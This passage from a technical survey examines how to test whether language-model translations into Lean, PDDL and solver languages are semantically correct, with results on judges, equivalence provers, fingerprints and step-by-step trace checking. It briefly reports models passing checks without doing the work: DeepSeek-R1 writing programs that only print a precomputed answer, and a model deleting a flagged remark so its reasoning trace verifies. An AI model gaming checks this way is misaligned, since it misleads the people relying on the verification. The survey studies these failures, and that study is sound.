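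Feedback also brings in harder statements. A model with a good command of the relevant definitions is more likely both to produce a translation that compiles at the first attempt and to get the meaning right. The counts fit this explanation. Of the 45 statements with an accepted translation before feedback, only 8 lost it afterwards. Another 9 already had a rejected translation. So at least 59 of the 76 valid but rejected translations belong to statements for which the model had previously produced nothing that compiled. For those statements, feedback replaced an obvious failure with one that can be found only by comparing the translation with the English.

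Some of these failures were avoidable. The agent with all three tools produced 67 translations that compiled but were not accepted, and for 34 of those statements, at least one of the agent's seven other versions produced an accepted translation. That count overstates what the model could reliably do, because each additional version was another chance for a lucky attempt or a lenient grade.

With search, a model can look up a definition instead of guessing until something compiles. When the agent already had Lean's messages but no drafts, adding search lowered the number of valid but rejected translations from 76 to 57. The number that compiled also fell, from 203 to 189, while the number accepted rose slightly, from 127 to 132.

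A long run is a useful warning sign. In the versions with feedback, 83% of runs that took one or two steps ended in an accepted translation, compared with 12% of runs that took 19 or more. The extra steps did not necessarily cause the errors, because difficult statements take longer and some long runs never compiled.

The compile rate can be higher for the worse system. Replacing GPT-5.2 with Gemini-2.5-Pro in the same agent lowered the share of statements that compiled from 87% to about 76%, but raised the share that the judges accepted from 57.7% to 64.8%. Gemini was also one of the judges, but this does not explain the result, because GPT-5.2 on its own also accepted more translations from the Gemini agent than from its own agent (147 against 134).

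### Two newer models

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. With one attempt and no tools, their output compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively, more than the GPT-5.2 agent had achieved using Lean. GPT-5.2 was the only judge for these runs because Gemini-2.5-Pro was not available. Using GPT-5.2 alone would have changed the results for at most three statements for each of the earlier systems. GPT-5.2 accepted 83.3% of the statements for each new model, compared with 20.7% for its own single attempts.

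This leaves gaps of 11.0 and 12.8 points, or 54 rejected translations in total. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed them and found translation errors in only 4, one by Astra and three by Opus. They attributed 32 rejections to the judge, 11 to defective textbook statements and 7 to a mixture of the two.

In the clearest error, Opus tried to count the different groups with n elements. Because of a default setting in Lean, the code compared every group using the same built-in multiplication and so counted them all as one group. The resulting theorem states that a certain product of partition numbers always equals 1, which is false for n = 4.

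There is evidence against the judge besides the reviewers' opinions. In nine cases, GPT-5.2 accepted one model's translation and rejected the other's, although Lean could prove the two equivalent. The proofs unfolded definitions or matched the statements part by part, so they are stronger evidence than the trivial equivalence that holds between any two theorems. In one of these pairs, the translations were identically worded, yet GPT-5.2 gave one a 10 and the other a 2. It was also inconsistent on textbook statements that are false as printed. For three of them, it rejected Opus's repaired versions and gave Astra's literal translations full marks. For a fourth, it did the opposite.

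The evidence does not yet establish that the new models rarely mistranslate. The errors found so far make up 0.5% of Astra's compiling translations and 1.4% of Opus's, but these figures are lower bounds because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, about 189 for each model. If strong models tend to make subtle mistakes, a judge may well accept them. The textbooks are public, so both models may also have seen the statements during training.

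The reviewers were not independent of the models under review. Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage, so it reviewed its own translations. When the two stages disagreed about whether a translation contained an error, the verdict from GPT-6.1 Sol, which comes from the same company as Astra, almost always prevailed. Counting every translation that either stage flagged raises the number of errors from 4 to 8, which is still a small share of 54.

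### When most rejections are mistakes

GPT-5.2 need not have become a worse judge for most of its rejections to be wrong. The share of rejections that are real errors depends on how often the translator errs as well as on how often the judge does. Let e be the share of compiling translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong translations that the judge accepts, and f the share of correct translations that it rejects. Then

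share of rejections that are real errors = e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

The numerator counts wrong translations that the judge rejects, and the denominator adds the correct ones that it also rejects. Zhang and colleagues take a judge with m = f = 10% as an illustration. For 1,000 compiling translations, the numbers are:

| | 30% are wrong | 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong translations that the judge rejects | 270 of 300 | 9 of 10 |
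| Correct translations that the judge rejects | 70 of 700 | 99 of 990 |
| Share of rejections that are real errors | 270/340 = 79% | 9/108 = 8% |

With these values of m and f, if fewer than 10% of the translations are wrong, less than half of the rejected ones are real errors. For the same reason, most positive results from a good medical test can be false when the disease is rare.

The formula also shows how little such a judge can reveal about a very good translator. If r is the share of compiling translations that the judge rejects, then r = e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f, and solving for the error rate gives

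e = (r − f) / (1 − m − f)

For Astra, r is 25 out of 214, or 11.7%. With m still at 10%, 4.5% of its translations would be wrong if f were 8%, and 0.9% if f were 11%. A three-point difference in f therefore changes the estimate about fivefold, and the human audits do not determine f that precisely. They suggest an f of about 8% for the agent's translations and 2% for Aristotle's, the latter based on a single rejection among 47 correct translations.

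Asking the judge to grade again leaves many of its wrong rejections in place. GPT-5.2 graded each rejected translation five more times, and 37 of the 50 that the review had cleared stayed rejected. Giving it the relevant Mathlib definitions did not help either. Of 16 rejected translations that people considered correct, it accepted the same 8 on regrading with or without the definitions.

The judge can still rank systems if m and f are roughly the same for all of them, because a system with more correct translations will then have more accepted ones. But estimating the error rate of the strongest models requires either people to read the accepted translations or a more exact test.

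### Planning problems, timetables and strings

Valid output can be wrong outside Lean too. In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) reviewed 34 studies in which language models wrote formal or semi-formal models of software. They found that the language models generally produced and repaired syntax well but struggled with semantic correctness.

Some simpler languages allow an exact test of meaning. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested translation into PDDL, a language for planning problems. A PDDL problem specifies a starting state and a goal, and a separate file lists the available actions. A program called a planner then looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal.

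Two PDDL problems can look different and mean the same thing. Suppose there are only two blocks, A and B, and the goal is for A to be on B. Then B must be on the table, so adding "B is on the table" to the goal changes nothing. With a third block C, the addition matters, because B could otherwise be on C. The test by Zuo and colleagues first adds to each goal every fact that must hold whenever the goal does. It then turns each problem into a graph of objects and facts and checks whether some renaming of the objects makes the graphs match. They prove that this gives the right answer for every pair of problems it covers, so the judge's error rates m and f are both zero. However, the test needs a correct PDDL reference for every problem, and Zuo and colleagues worked out an efficient version of the test for only three kinds of planning task.

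GPT-4o's output was syntactically valid for 96.1% of the descriptions, and a planner could solve 94.4% of the resulting problems, but only 24.8% were correct, so most of the plans solved a different problem from the one described. Gemma 2 27B, the best of the models trained further on the task, got 34.2% correct.

Many of the errors came from models declaring types for the objects although the version of PDDL in the prompt did not use them. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, so the 24.8% understates how often GPT-4o got the content of a problem right. The models also date from 2024, so the results don't show what current models can do. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) still cites the two percentages as evidence that translation is the bottleneck in verifying the plans of AI agents.

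Other studies judge a translation by the answer it leads to. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, on meeting scheduling, trip planning and logic puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program to find the answer, in ordinary Python or with the solver Z3. If the program crashed or found no solution, the model could revise it up to five times.

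Syntax errors were rare, and revision removed most of them. Wrong plans persisted because a program that runs and prints a wrong plan does not trigger a revision. Amonkar and colleagues examined a sample of failures by hand and found that 95% of Qwen3's errors in meaning were wrongly defined constraints. In one case, the program set a meeting time to 9:16 instead of 9:18, a mistake that the solver's error messages cannot reveal. The four models trained to reason at length did better by answering directly than by writing a program in 12 of 16 comparisons.

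A correct answer also doesn't prove that a program translated the constraints correctly. For example, a program that wrongly ends the working day at four o'clock instead of five can still find a good meeting time if everyone is free at ten. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a whole itinerary in its reasoning and then wrote a program that only printed it. Such a program runs without errors and may print the right answer, but it doesn't translate any of the constraints.

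Valid output can be almost always correct when the requirements are simple and the language is familiar. In *LLM-based Satisfiability Checking of String Requirements by Consistent Data and Checker Generation*, Chen, Babikian and colleagues (2025) asked four models to turn requirements such as "an email address must contain exactly one @" into programs that check a string. They tested each program on five strings that meet the requirement and five that violate it. Every Python program was syntactically valid. All the Python programs from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 also passed all ten tests, as did at least 98% of those from the small model Llama 3.1 8B.

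The same requirements were harder to express in the input language of SMT solvers. When GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 translated one requirement at a time, over 85% of their formulas were valid and over 75% passed the tests. Llama scored below 20% on both measures. A solver could also try to prove each formula equivalent to a hand-written version, and it succeeded for nearly as many formulas as had passed the tests. No such proof was available for the Python programs, so their perfect score means only that testing on ten strings revealed no mistake.

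Chen and colleagues use these programs to check a model's own answers. The model proposes a string meant to meet a set of requirements, and the programs it wrote earlier test the string. Chen and colleagues warn that the answer and the program can both be wrong and still agree. For example, a model that reads "at least one full stop after the @" as "at least one full stop" may propose the address "ana.b@com", and a program based on the same misreading will accept it.

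## Tests of semantic correctness

A test of semantic correctness can compare the candidate translation with a formal translation of the same sentence that people have already checked. If none exists, a language model has to supply something else to compare the candidate with, such as a translation back into English, a grade, an example or a list of consequences.

### Counting the parts that match

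Smatch, for AMR graphs, and Counter, for discourse structures, measure how much of the candidate also occurs in the reference. Both programs match variables by starting with some assignment and making changes that produce more matches until no change helps. This search can stop before finding the best assignment, so Abzianidze and colleagues restart it ten times. If every attempt misses the best assignment, the score is too low.

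Counter treats synonymous word senses as equal. It also ignores a REF clause if another clause in the same box already gives the referent a concept. This leaves 10 of the 14 clauses in the structure for "Tom isn't afraid of anything". Two faulty versions of that structure then score as follows:

| Candidate | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation removed: "Tom is afraid of something" | 9/9 | 9/10 | 94.7 |
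| Roles swapped: "Nothing is afraid of Tom" | 8/10 | 8/10 | 80.0 |

The candidate that contradicts the sentence scores almost 95, because the negation is a single clause and every clause has the same weight. A correct structure with one debatable word sense would match 9 of 10 clauses in each direction and score only 90, so no pass mark can separate correct structures from incorrect ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)*, apply a similar idea to Lean. Lean's own software first fills in omitted types and expands abbreviations. A program then turns each statement into a tree of operators and their arguments, and counts the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to get from one tree to the other. Renaming a bound variable is free. If d edits turn tree T₁ into T₂, and |T| is the number of nodes in a tree, then

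score = 1 − d / max(|T₁|, |T₂|)

A candidate passes if its score is above a chosen threshold. If each edit counts as 1, this measure has the same weakness as Counter. The tree for x + y = z has five nodes. Changing it to y + x = z takes two relabellings, so the score is 0.6. Changing it to x − y = z takes one, so the score is 0.8, although the claim is different. The definition allows additional steps to count as 0, such as swapping the terms of a sum, but someone has to choose them.

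GTED agreed with human verdicts on 69.9% of translations of problems from ProofNet. BLEU, which only measures overlap in wording, did equally well. About a quarter of the translations that GTED accepted were wrong.

### Proofs in both directions

Two correct translations may look different, but each should be derivable from the other. *ProofBridge* describes proving two Lean theorems equivalent as tractable. But a strong prover can prove any two theorems equivalent by proving each one separately. In *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore limit the prover's tools. They call their test BEq, short for "bidirectional extended definitional equivalence".

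To test whether the reference implies the candidate, the program states the reference as a Lean theorem with "sorry" in place of a proof, so that other proofs can use it. It then tries to prove the candidate, first with *exact?*, a command that searches for a known result that finishes the proof. If that fails, a language model generates several short proofs built from eleven basic tactics. A proof counts only if it uses the reference. The program then swaps the two statements and repeats the test. The pair passes if both directions succeed.

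One of their examples is the theorem that a finite group G with an even number of elements has an element other than 1 that is its own inverse. The reference writes the hypothesis as "Even (card G)", where card G is the number of elements. The candidate writes it as "card G % 2 = 0", which means that dividing the number by 2 leaves no remainder. Two lines are enough to get from one to the other:

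```
have h' : Even (card G) := by exact?
exact reference h'
```

The first line converts the candidate's hypothesis into the reference's, and the second applies the reference.

The limit determines which statements the test counts as the same. The test is based on the idea that people regard two statements as equivalent when a short proof connects them. Without any proof tools, the test would reduce to Lean's definitional equality, which is too strict, and with unrestricted tools it would accept any pair of theorems. The eleven tactics can introduce assumptions, split cases, supply examples, rewrite with equations and apply results, but they exclude stronger automation such as Lean's simplifier.

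Experts judged 70 of 200 test pairs equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of those and none of the other 130. That is a good result, but with only 51 acceptances, the true share of acceptances that are wrong could still be as high as about 6%.

BEq's results also depend on which language model writes the proofs. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) replaces the model with a fixed list of proof strategies in a version called BEq+. BEq+ recognized 48.3% of the correct translations in a benchmark, compared with 30.9% for `exact?` alone. *ITPEval* (2026), which tests translation between proof assistants, also uses fixed tactics instead of a model so that others can reproduce its results.

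### When a limited prover accepts too much

Even with restricted tools, the prover can sometimes ignore the other statement. *AIProver* (2026) notes that any statement implies a theorem that automation can prove unaided. If the reference is "x + 0 = x for every number x" and the candidate is "5 + 0 = 5", the candidate follows from the reference, and the prover can prove the reference without using the candidate. BEq+ would then accept a special case as a full translation. *AIProver* therefore checks whether either statement is provable alone and, if so, counts both directions as failed. Without exceptions, this rule would also reject correct translations of easy theorems.

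Li and colleagues built a set of 100 non-equivalent pairs to expose this kind of mistake, and BEq+ accepted 54 of them. It accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement contained an extra claim that was easy to prove, and 13 of the 14 that paired a statement with an unrelated true fact. The set is deliberately difficult and includes all ten false acceptances they found in an ordinary benchmark of 1,303 pairs. On that benchmark, about 4% of BEq+'s acceptances were wrong.

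A custom program inspects the proof term that Lean checks. One of its checks repeats the steps of the proof without the other statement. If the proof still succeeds, the other statement was unnecessary, and the program discards the proof. The program accepted none of the 100 difficult pairs and made no false acceptances on the benchmark.

It also found slightly more of the equivalent pairs than BEq+, 65.6% against 61.8%. Li and colleagues had revised the labels used for these figures, changing 102 pairs from "equivalent" to "not equivalent". People made the final decisions, but in 88 cases the team reviewed the label because its own programs had failed to certify the pair, which tends to raise the programs' measured recall. With the original labels, the figures are 51.4% and 48.8%.

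The problem gets worse as provers improve. When its instructions allowed any proof that compiled, GPT-5.6 Sol proved both directions for 45 of 104 non-equivalent pairs. The audit accepted none of these pairs. When the model was told to use the other statement faithfully, the audit certified its proofs for 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, compared with 266 for the search program without a language model. A stronger prover can therefore find more equivalent pairs if a separate program audits its proofs.

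### What a failed search means

When the prover does not find an acceptable proof, the statements may differ, or they may be equivalent in a way that the available steps cannot show. In the GTED experiments, BEq proved 8 pairs equivalent on ProofNet, 16% of the translations that people considered correct. It had found 73% of the equivalent pairs in its original evaluation.

More computing time may not help. When Li and colleagues gave their search program 8.9 times as much processor time, it accepted at most three more of the 407 equivalent pairs. Many of the remaining pairs needed a step the program could not take, such as constructing a new object to which the other statement applies. GPT-5.6 Sol could take such steps, but it left 77 pairs without a certificate. For 57 of them, the audit had rejected a proof that compiled, and for the other 20, the model had not produced a complete pair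 of proofs.

A proof in exactly one direction is more informative than no proof, because it often means that one statement is a special case of the other or omits part of it. With the same instructions, the audit certified exactly one direction for 67 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs but only 50 of the 407 equivalent ones. *AIProver* uses the two directions separately when training a translator, so a nearly correct translation can score higher than an unrelated statement.

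### Translation back into English

In *back-translation*, a language model receives only the formal statement and translates it into English. A person or another model then compares the translation with the original sentence. This requires no reference formalization, and someone who does not know Lean can read both English texts.

The method depends on the English describing what the code means, which may differ from what its names suggest. In the exercise about matrix groups, a model would naturally translate A⁻¹ as "the inverse of A". This translation matches the textbook but leaves out Mathlib's convention for matrices without an inverse, and that convention makes the Lean statement false.

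A model that translates a formal statement back into natural language may recognise a famous theorem and give its usual wording despite a mistake in the code. A poor back-translation can also make a correct formal statement look wrong. Comparing the back-translation with the original text does not, on its own, show which translation introduced a difference.

### Model judges and shared mistakes

A model judge takes the sentence and the formal statement together and classifies whether they match. This avoids translating the formal statement back into English, but the judge must still interpret each symbol correctly and detect omissions. Some researchers sample many verdicts from one model and take a majority vote.

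The BEq study tested this on its 200 pairs, with 16 votes on each. With DeepSeek-V2.5 as the judge, 71% of the accepted pairs were equivalent. With a smaller model, InternLM2-Math-Plus-20B, 40% were, barely more than the 35% from accepting every pair. These models are old, but with any model, voting reduces random variation between answers and doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

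Using different models as judges helps if they make different mistakes. In Zhang and colleagues' study of textbook translations, Gemini-2.5-Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, or 98.7%. Gemini was the more lenient judge, accepting at least as many translations as GPT-5.2 from every system. Zhang and colleagues also caution that different language models make correlated errors, so the overlap is not independent confirmation.

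A simple model shows how much correlation matters. Suppose each of two judges wrongly accepts a share m of the bad translations, and their mistakes have correlation ρ (the Greek letter rho). The share that both accept is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

For m = 10%, the probability that both judges are mistaken is 1% if their mistakes are independent, 5.5% if the correlation ρ is 0.5, and 10% if they always make the same mistakes, in which case the second judge adds nothing. Several judges are likely to make the same mistake about a convention that few readers know.

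Adding a judge from a third company tests whether the results depend on the original pair. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 120 of 131 translations by the GPT-5.2 agent that both other judges had accepted, and rejected 54 of 64 that they had not. This agreement suggests that the results do not depend heavily on the choice of judges, although all three may share some errors.

### Concrete examples

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) presents Semantic Self-Verification, which automates the way people often check a general formula by trying particular cases. A language model translates a logic puzzle into constraints for the solver Z3. For each constraint, the model also writes one situation that the English allows and one that it forbids, and translates both into the solver's language.

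One puzzle is about technicians who repair radios, televisions and video recorders. It includes the condition that Stacy does not repair any type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A model might translate it with the wrong quantifier:

- Wrong: ∃m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))
- Right: ∀m ¬(Repairs(Stacy, m) ∧ Repairs(Yolanda, m))

The wrong version requires only that there be some type of machine that they do not both repair. The solver combines each version with each example and reports whether both can be true:

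| Example | Expected | Wrong version | Right version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacy repairs radios and Yolanda repairs televisions | possible | possible | possible |
| Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions | impossible | possible | impossible |

The wrong version fails because it allows the forbidden situation. The program can then give the failed example to the language model and ask for a repair. It marks the final answer as verified only if every constraint passes both of its examples and the program meets some further conditions on its form.

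Two examples per constraint may not be enough to catch a mistake. For "Every student read a book", suppose that in the allowed situation Ana is a student who read the book *Emma*, and in the forbidden one she is a student who read no book. Candidate (c), where books read students, fails because it allows the forbidden situation. Candidate (d), where everything is a student who read a book, passes both tests. An allowed situation that included something other than a student would have exposed the mistake.

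Raza and Milic-Frayling tested the method with GPT-4 on five sets of reasoning questions. In the table, coverage is the share of answers the program marked as verified, and precision is the share of verified answers that were right.

| Questions | Accuracy on all answers | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT (law school admission tests) | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% |
| FOLIO | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% |
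| LogicalDeduction | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 100% | 66.0% | 100% |
| ProofWriter | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% |

They attribute every error among the verified answers to mistakes in the datasets' answer keys, and precision is 100% throughout after their corrections. They confirmed the corrections to the law school questions against the original test answers.

The evidence that verification works comes mainly from the hardest questions. On PrOntoQA, every answer was right, so any set of verified answers would have had perfect precision. On AR-LSAT, unverified answers were much more likely to be wrong than verified ones, but the program verified answers to only about 50 of the 230 questions. The precision figure for FOLIO is also based on about 50 verified answers.

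The study measures precision on final answers, so it gives more direct evidence about when to trust a multiple-choice answer than about how many formalisations are correct.

With the weaker GPT-3.5, coverage fell to between 0 and 16.2%, and five wrong answers passed verification. In one, the model had translated "Fiona is quiet" as its negation in both the constraint and the example, so the two agreed. In another, it had used a single predicate for "nice" and "kind", and no example distinguished them. The method relies on examples being easier to translate than general rules, which seems to hold in most cases. In a sample of failed verifications, only the example was wrong in 10%, and both the example and the program were wrong in another 23%.

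### Testing what follows from a statement

Mohammad and Sheikh replace examples with more general statements in a method called Bidirectional Provability Fingerprinting. A language model reads the sentence and writes *probes*, which include consequences of the sentence, conditions sufficient for it, and claims that should not follow from it. A prover then tests how each probe relates to the candidate. The *fingerprint* of a candidate F consists of two sets:

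- the probes P for which the background theory proves F → P
- the probes P for which it proves P → F

Both directions matter because a candidate that is too strong still implies everything that the sentence implies, and a candidate that is too weak still follows from everything that is sufficient for the sentence. Suppose the speaker of the student sentence meant (a), on which the students may have read different books. Three probes are enough to distinguish the candidates:

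| Probe | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow that if Ana is a student, she read a book? | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Does it follow that Ana read a book, whether or not she is a student? | no | no | no | yes |
| Does the candidate follow if every student read a book that no other student read? | yes | no | no | no |

In mathematics, the method works best when the candidate is false. One candidate in the study dropped the word "closed" from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The altered statement implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on the open interval (0, 1), which is false and does not follow from the original theorem. A probe about this function exposes the mistake.

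Fingerprinting, like BEq, can accept a mistranslation that is itself a theorem. A perfect prover could prove any two theorems equivalent, so all theorems would have the same fingerprint, and the swapped version of the extreme value theorem would pass. In practice, any differences between the fingerprints of true statements arise because the prover has only 30 seconds per query.

#### How well fingerprints detect mistakes

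Mohammad and Sheikh built DriftBench to measure detection. It is a collection of about 2,100 English sentences paired with Lean statements, more than half of which contain deliberate changes, such as reordered quantifiers or missing hypotheses. The table shows the share of changed statements each method detected when it wrongly flagged about 3% of the faithful ones (2% for type checking).

| Method | Detected |
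|---|---|
| Type checking | 11.4% |
| Flagging statements that the prover cannot prove | 41.2% |
| Back-translation | 58.9% |
| Model judge | 63.3% |
| Fingerprints with general probes | 83.2% |
| Fingerprints with probes aimed at particular mistakes | 89.6% |

The paper's abstract gives 41.2% as the figure for type checking, but its table of results gives that figure for provability.

The benchmark favours the fingerprinting system, which has the highest score. A program made the benchmark's faulty Lean statements by applying fixed rules for a few kinds of mistake. The fingerprinting system applies similar rules to the English sentence and prompts a model for probes that distinguish the original from the changed version, so it looks for the same kinds of mistake.

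A fairer test uses a separate set of 384 translations written by a language model, which contain mistakes the model made by itself. On this set, fingerprints still agreed with the experts more than the model judge did, at 0.77 versus 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two experts agreed with each other at 0.81.

#### How many probes are enough?

Mohammad and Sheikh also derive a guarantee. Let α be the probability that a randomly chosen probe exposes a given mistake. If the probes are independent, the probability that k of them all miss it is (1 − α)ᵏ, which is at most e^(−αk). This is no more than δ if

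k ≥ (1/α) log(1/δ)

where log is the natural logarithm. The hardest mistakes to expose involve type coercion, such as using natural numbers where the sentence is about integers. For these, the estimated α is 0.31. With δ = 0.01, the formula gives 4.605/0.31 = 14.9, so 15 probes should give a 99% chance of detection.

This assumes that the prover answers every query it needs to. The study estimates that it fails with probability 0.07 per probe, and lowers the guarantee by that amount for each one. The corrected lower bound on the chance of detection is 1 − δ − 0.07k, where δ is now the probability that all k probes miss:

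| Probes | Chance that all miss, at most | Deduction for the prover | Guaranteed detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 15 | 0.01 | 1.05 | −0.06 |
| 32 | 0.00005 | 2.24 | −1.24 |

The guaranteed lower bound on the probability is highest with five probes, at only 44%. With 15 probes the bound is already 0 or less, so it guarantees nothing, since no probability is below 0. The main experiments use 32 probes, where the bound is even lower.

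The correction is much too pessimistic because it treats one unanswered query as a failure of the whole test. If the prover's failures are independent, as the paper's proof assumes, the probability that a probe exposes the mistake and gets an answer is 0.31 × 0.93 = 0.288. Sixteen probes are then enough for a 99% chance of catching the mistake.

The measured results do not support that figure either. With 32 probes, the method detected only 66% of the type-coercion errors. Part of the difference arises because the experiment flagged statements based on their overall scores, whereas the formula counts a single revealing probe as a detection. α is also an average. Some mistakes may be easy to expose, while others may have no revealing probe, and more probes of the same kind would not find those.

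#### Who translates the probes?

The probes begin as English sentences, so a language model has to translate them into Lean before the prover can use them. A type checker removes only the translations that do not compile. A model also predicts the labels that specify which probes should follow from the sentence.

In the experiments, a leading translator produced unfaithful statements 19.4% of the time. If the probes had the same error rate, about 6 of 32 would be wrong. The method accepts a candidate only if at least 93% of its results, by weight, match expectations, which allows two mismatches in 32 if all probes have equal weight. Six faulty probes could therefore send a correct candidate to a human reviewer. The false-positive rate of about 3% suggests that this rarely happens, perhaps because most probes are simpler than the original sentence.

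A more serious problem arises when the probes and the candidate share a mistake. If the model misinterprets "or" as "one or the other but not both", it can write probes that a candidate with the same error will pass.

### Agreement between translations

All these tests replace one unchecked translation with agreement among several. They differ in where the additional translations come from, and therefore in which mistakes can go unnoticed:

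| Test | What has to agree with the candidate | A mistake that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Smatch, Counter, GTED, BEq | a reference that people have checked | a condition missing from both |
| Back-translation | a model's English version of the code | a symbol whose name is misleading |
| Model judge | the judge's own reading of sentence and code | a convention that the judge does not know |
| Semantic Self-Verification | translated examples | the same negation added to both |
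| Fingerprints | translated consequences and conditions | a word misread in the same way throughout |

Agreement can also help to choose a translation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, found that a language model is considerably more likely to produce at least one correct translation in several attempts than in a single attempt. They therefore score the candidates for consistency and keep the one with the highest score.

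If most candidates are equivalent to (a) and a few reverse the arguments, choosing the largest group of equivalent candidates removes the reversal. This can't correct a mistake that every candidate shares, such as leaving "non-empty" out of a theorem, and more attempts by the same model would only make the agreement look stronger. A translation from a different source, such as a person or a hand-written grammar, is more likely to reveal the mistake.

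## Checking a reasoning trace step by step

The tests described so far compare one sentence with one formula. In a reasoning trace, each step should also follow from the question, background knowledge or earlier steps, and a solver can check whether it does.

To check a reasoning trace, a program first splits it into steps. A language model identifies the premises the first step relies on and translates both the step and its premises into formulas. A solver or proof assistant then determines whether the step's formula follows from the premises. If it does, the program adds the formula to a set that later steps can use and repeats the process for the next step.

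### A trace about benefits

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply the loop to reasoning outside mathematics and programming, with Z3 as the solver. In their example, the question is whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, qualifies for benefits in 2023. A document supplies the rule that a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with their parent. The trace has four short steps:

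| Step | Formula | New premise and its source |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie) | the same formula, from the question |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | ∀x ∀y (age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)), from common sense |
| 3. A child of 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies. | ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x)) | the same formula with "< 21" in place of "≤ 18", from the document |
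| 4. Charlie qualifies in 2023. | Qualifies(charlie) | none |

At step 1 the accepted set is empty, so the step cannot follow from it. A language model searches the question for a premise and finds one with the same formula as the step. Step 2 needs a fact that neither the question nor the document contains, namely that a person's age is at most the current year minus their year of birth. VeriCoT adds this fact and labels it common sense. Together with step 1, this fact gives an upper limit of 2023 − 2005 = 18 on the person's age.

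The rule in step 3 is narrower than the one in the document, but it still follows, because everyone aged 18 or younger is under 21. Step 4 follows from the first three steps alone. The program returns the verdicts and a list of the added premises with their sources, so a person can inspect those three premises instead of searching the text for gaps.

The language model translates each step using the symbols that earlier steps introduced. If these are not enough, as with "age" in step 2, a second prompt has the model declare new ones before it retries the translation. Reusing symbols is necessary because a solver treats LivesWith and ResidesWith as unrelated, so a rule about the first would not apply to a fact about the second.

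### When a step fails

VeriCoT gives one of three verdicts to a step that does not pass. A step is a *contradiction* if its negation follows from the accepted formulas. For example, "Charlie does not qualify" would be a contradiction at the end of the trace above. A step is *ungrounded* if neither it nor its negation follows from them and the model finds no acceptable premises that would make the step follow. A step is *untranslatable* if the model could not write it in the solver's language.

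The first two verdicts are easy to confuse. If step 2 put Charlie's age at 15 or less, the step would be ungrounded by the system's own definitions, although Feng and colleagues say the system would report a contradiction. The premise about ages sets only an upper limit of 18, so a structure in which Charlie is 14 satisfies the formulas for both the premise and the step. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, for example that a person's age is at least the difference in years minus one, which would make Charlie 17 or 18.

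The verdict also depends on which premises the system has collected so far. In a puzzle about animals, one step contained the claim that the mouse eats the tiger and that no other animal eats anything. The puzzle includes the sentence "The rabbit eats the dog", so the claim is false. VeriCoT labeled the claim ungrounded because the system adds premises only when a step needs them and had not yet translated that sentence.

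In the published algorithm, the program records an ungrounded step as an error, then adds it to the accepted set. The whole trace still fails, but later steps can pass by relying on the rejected one. This helps to locate further errors, since one gap does not make every later step fail. However, a pass for a late step has little value unless all the earlier steps passed too.

A trace about American tax law contained an untranslatable step. The question was whether a section on agricultural labour applied to a farm worker called Bob and his employer Alice. The step included a remark that there might be jurisdictional implications because Alice is an American employer, and the solver's language has no direct way to express "might". When the model was told that the step was untranslatable, it deleted the remark, and the remaining three steps passed. The deletion did no harm here, but a model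 can also pass the check by deleting a warning that matters.

### How many traces pass

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three sets of questions. ProofWriter consists of small artificial collections of facts and rules. BioASQ pairs biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures.

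| Questions | Number | Verified traces | Right answers, verified traces | Right answers, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 400 | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 340 | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 367 | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, a verified trace is much more likely to end in a right answer than an unverified one. On the biomedical and legal sets, the verdict is a weak guide to whether the answer is right. Only about 86 biomedical traces and 56 legal ones passed, so chance could explain the differences. About four in five of the traces that failed still ended in the right answer, so a failed check is poor evidence that an answer is wrong.

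These figures concern final answers. A trace can contain an invalid step and still reach the right answer, and the study does not report how often human readers judged the steps of verified traces to be valid.

Nearly all the traces that pass depend on premises that a language model supplied. In a version of the system that did not add these premises, the share of verified traces fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People and models leave out a great deal when they reason in ordinary language, and a solver cannot fill the gaps.

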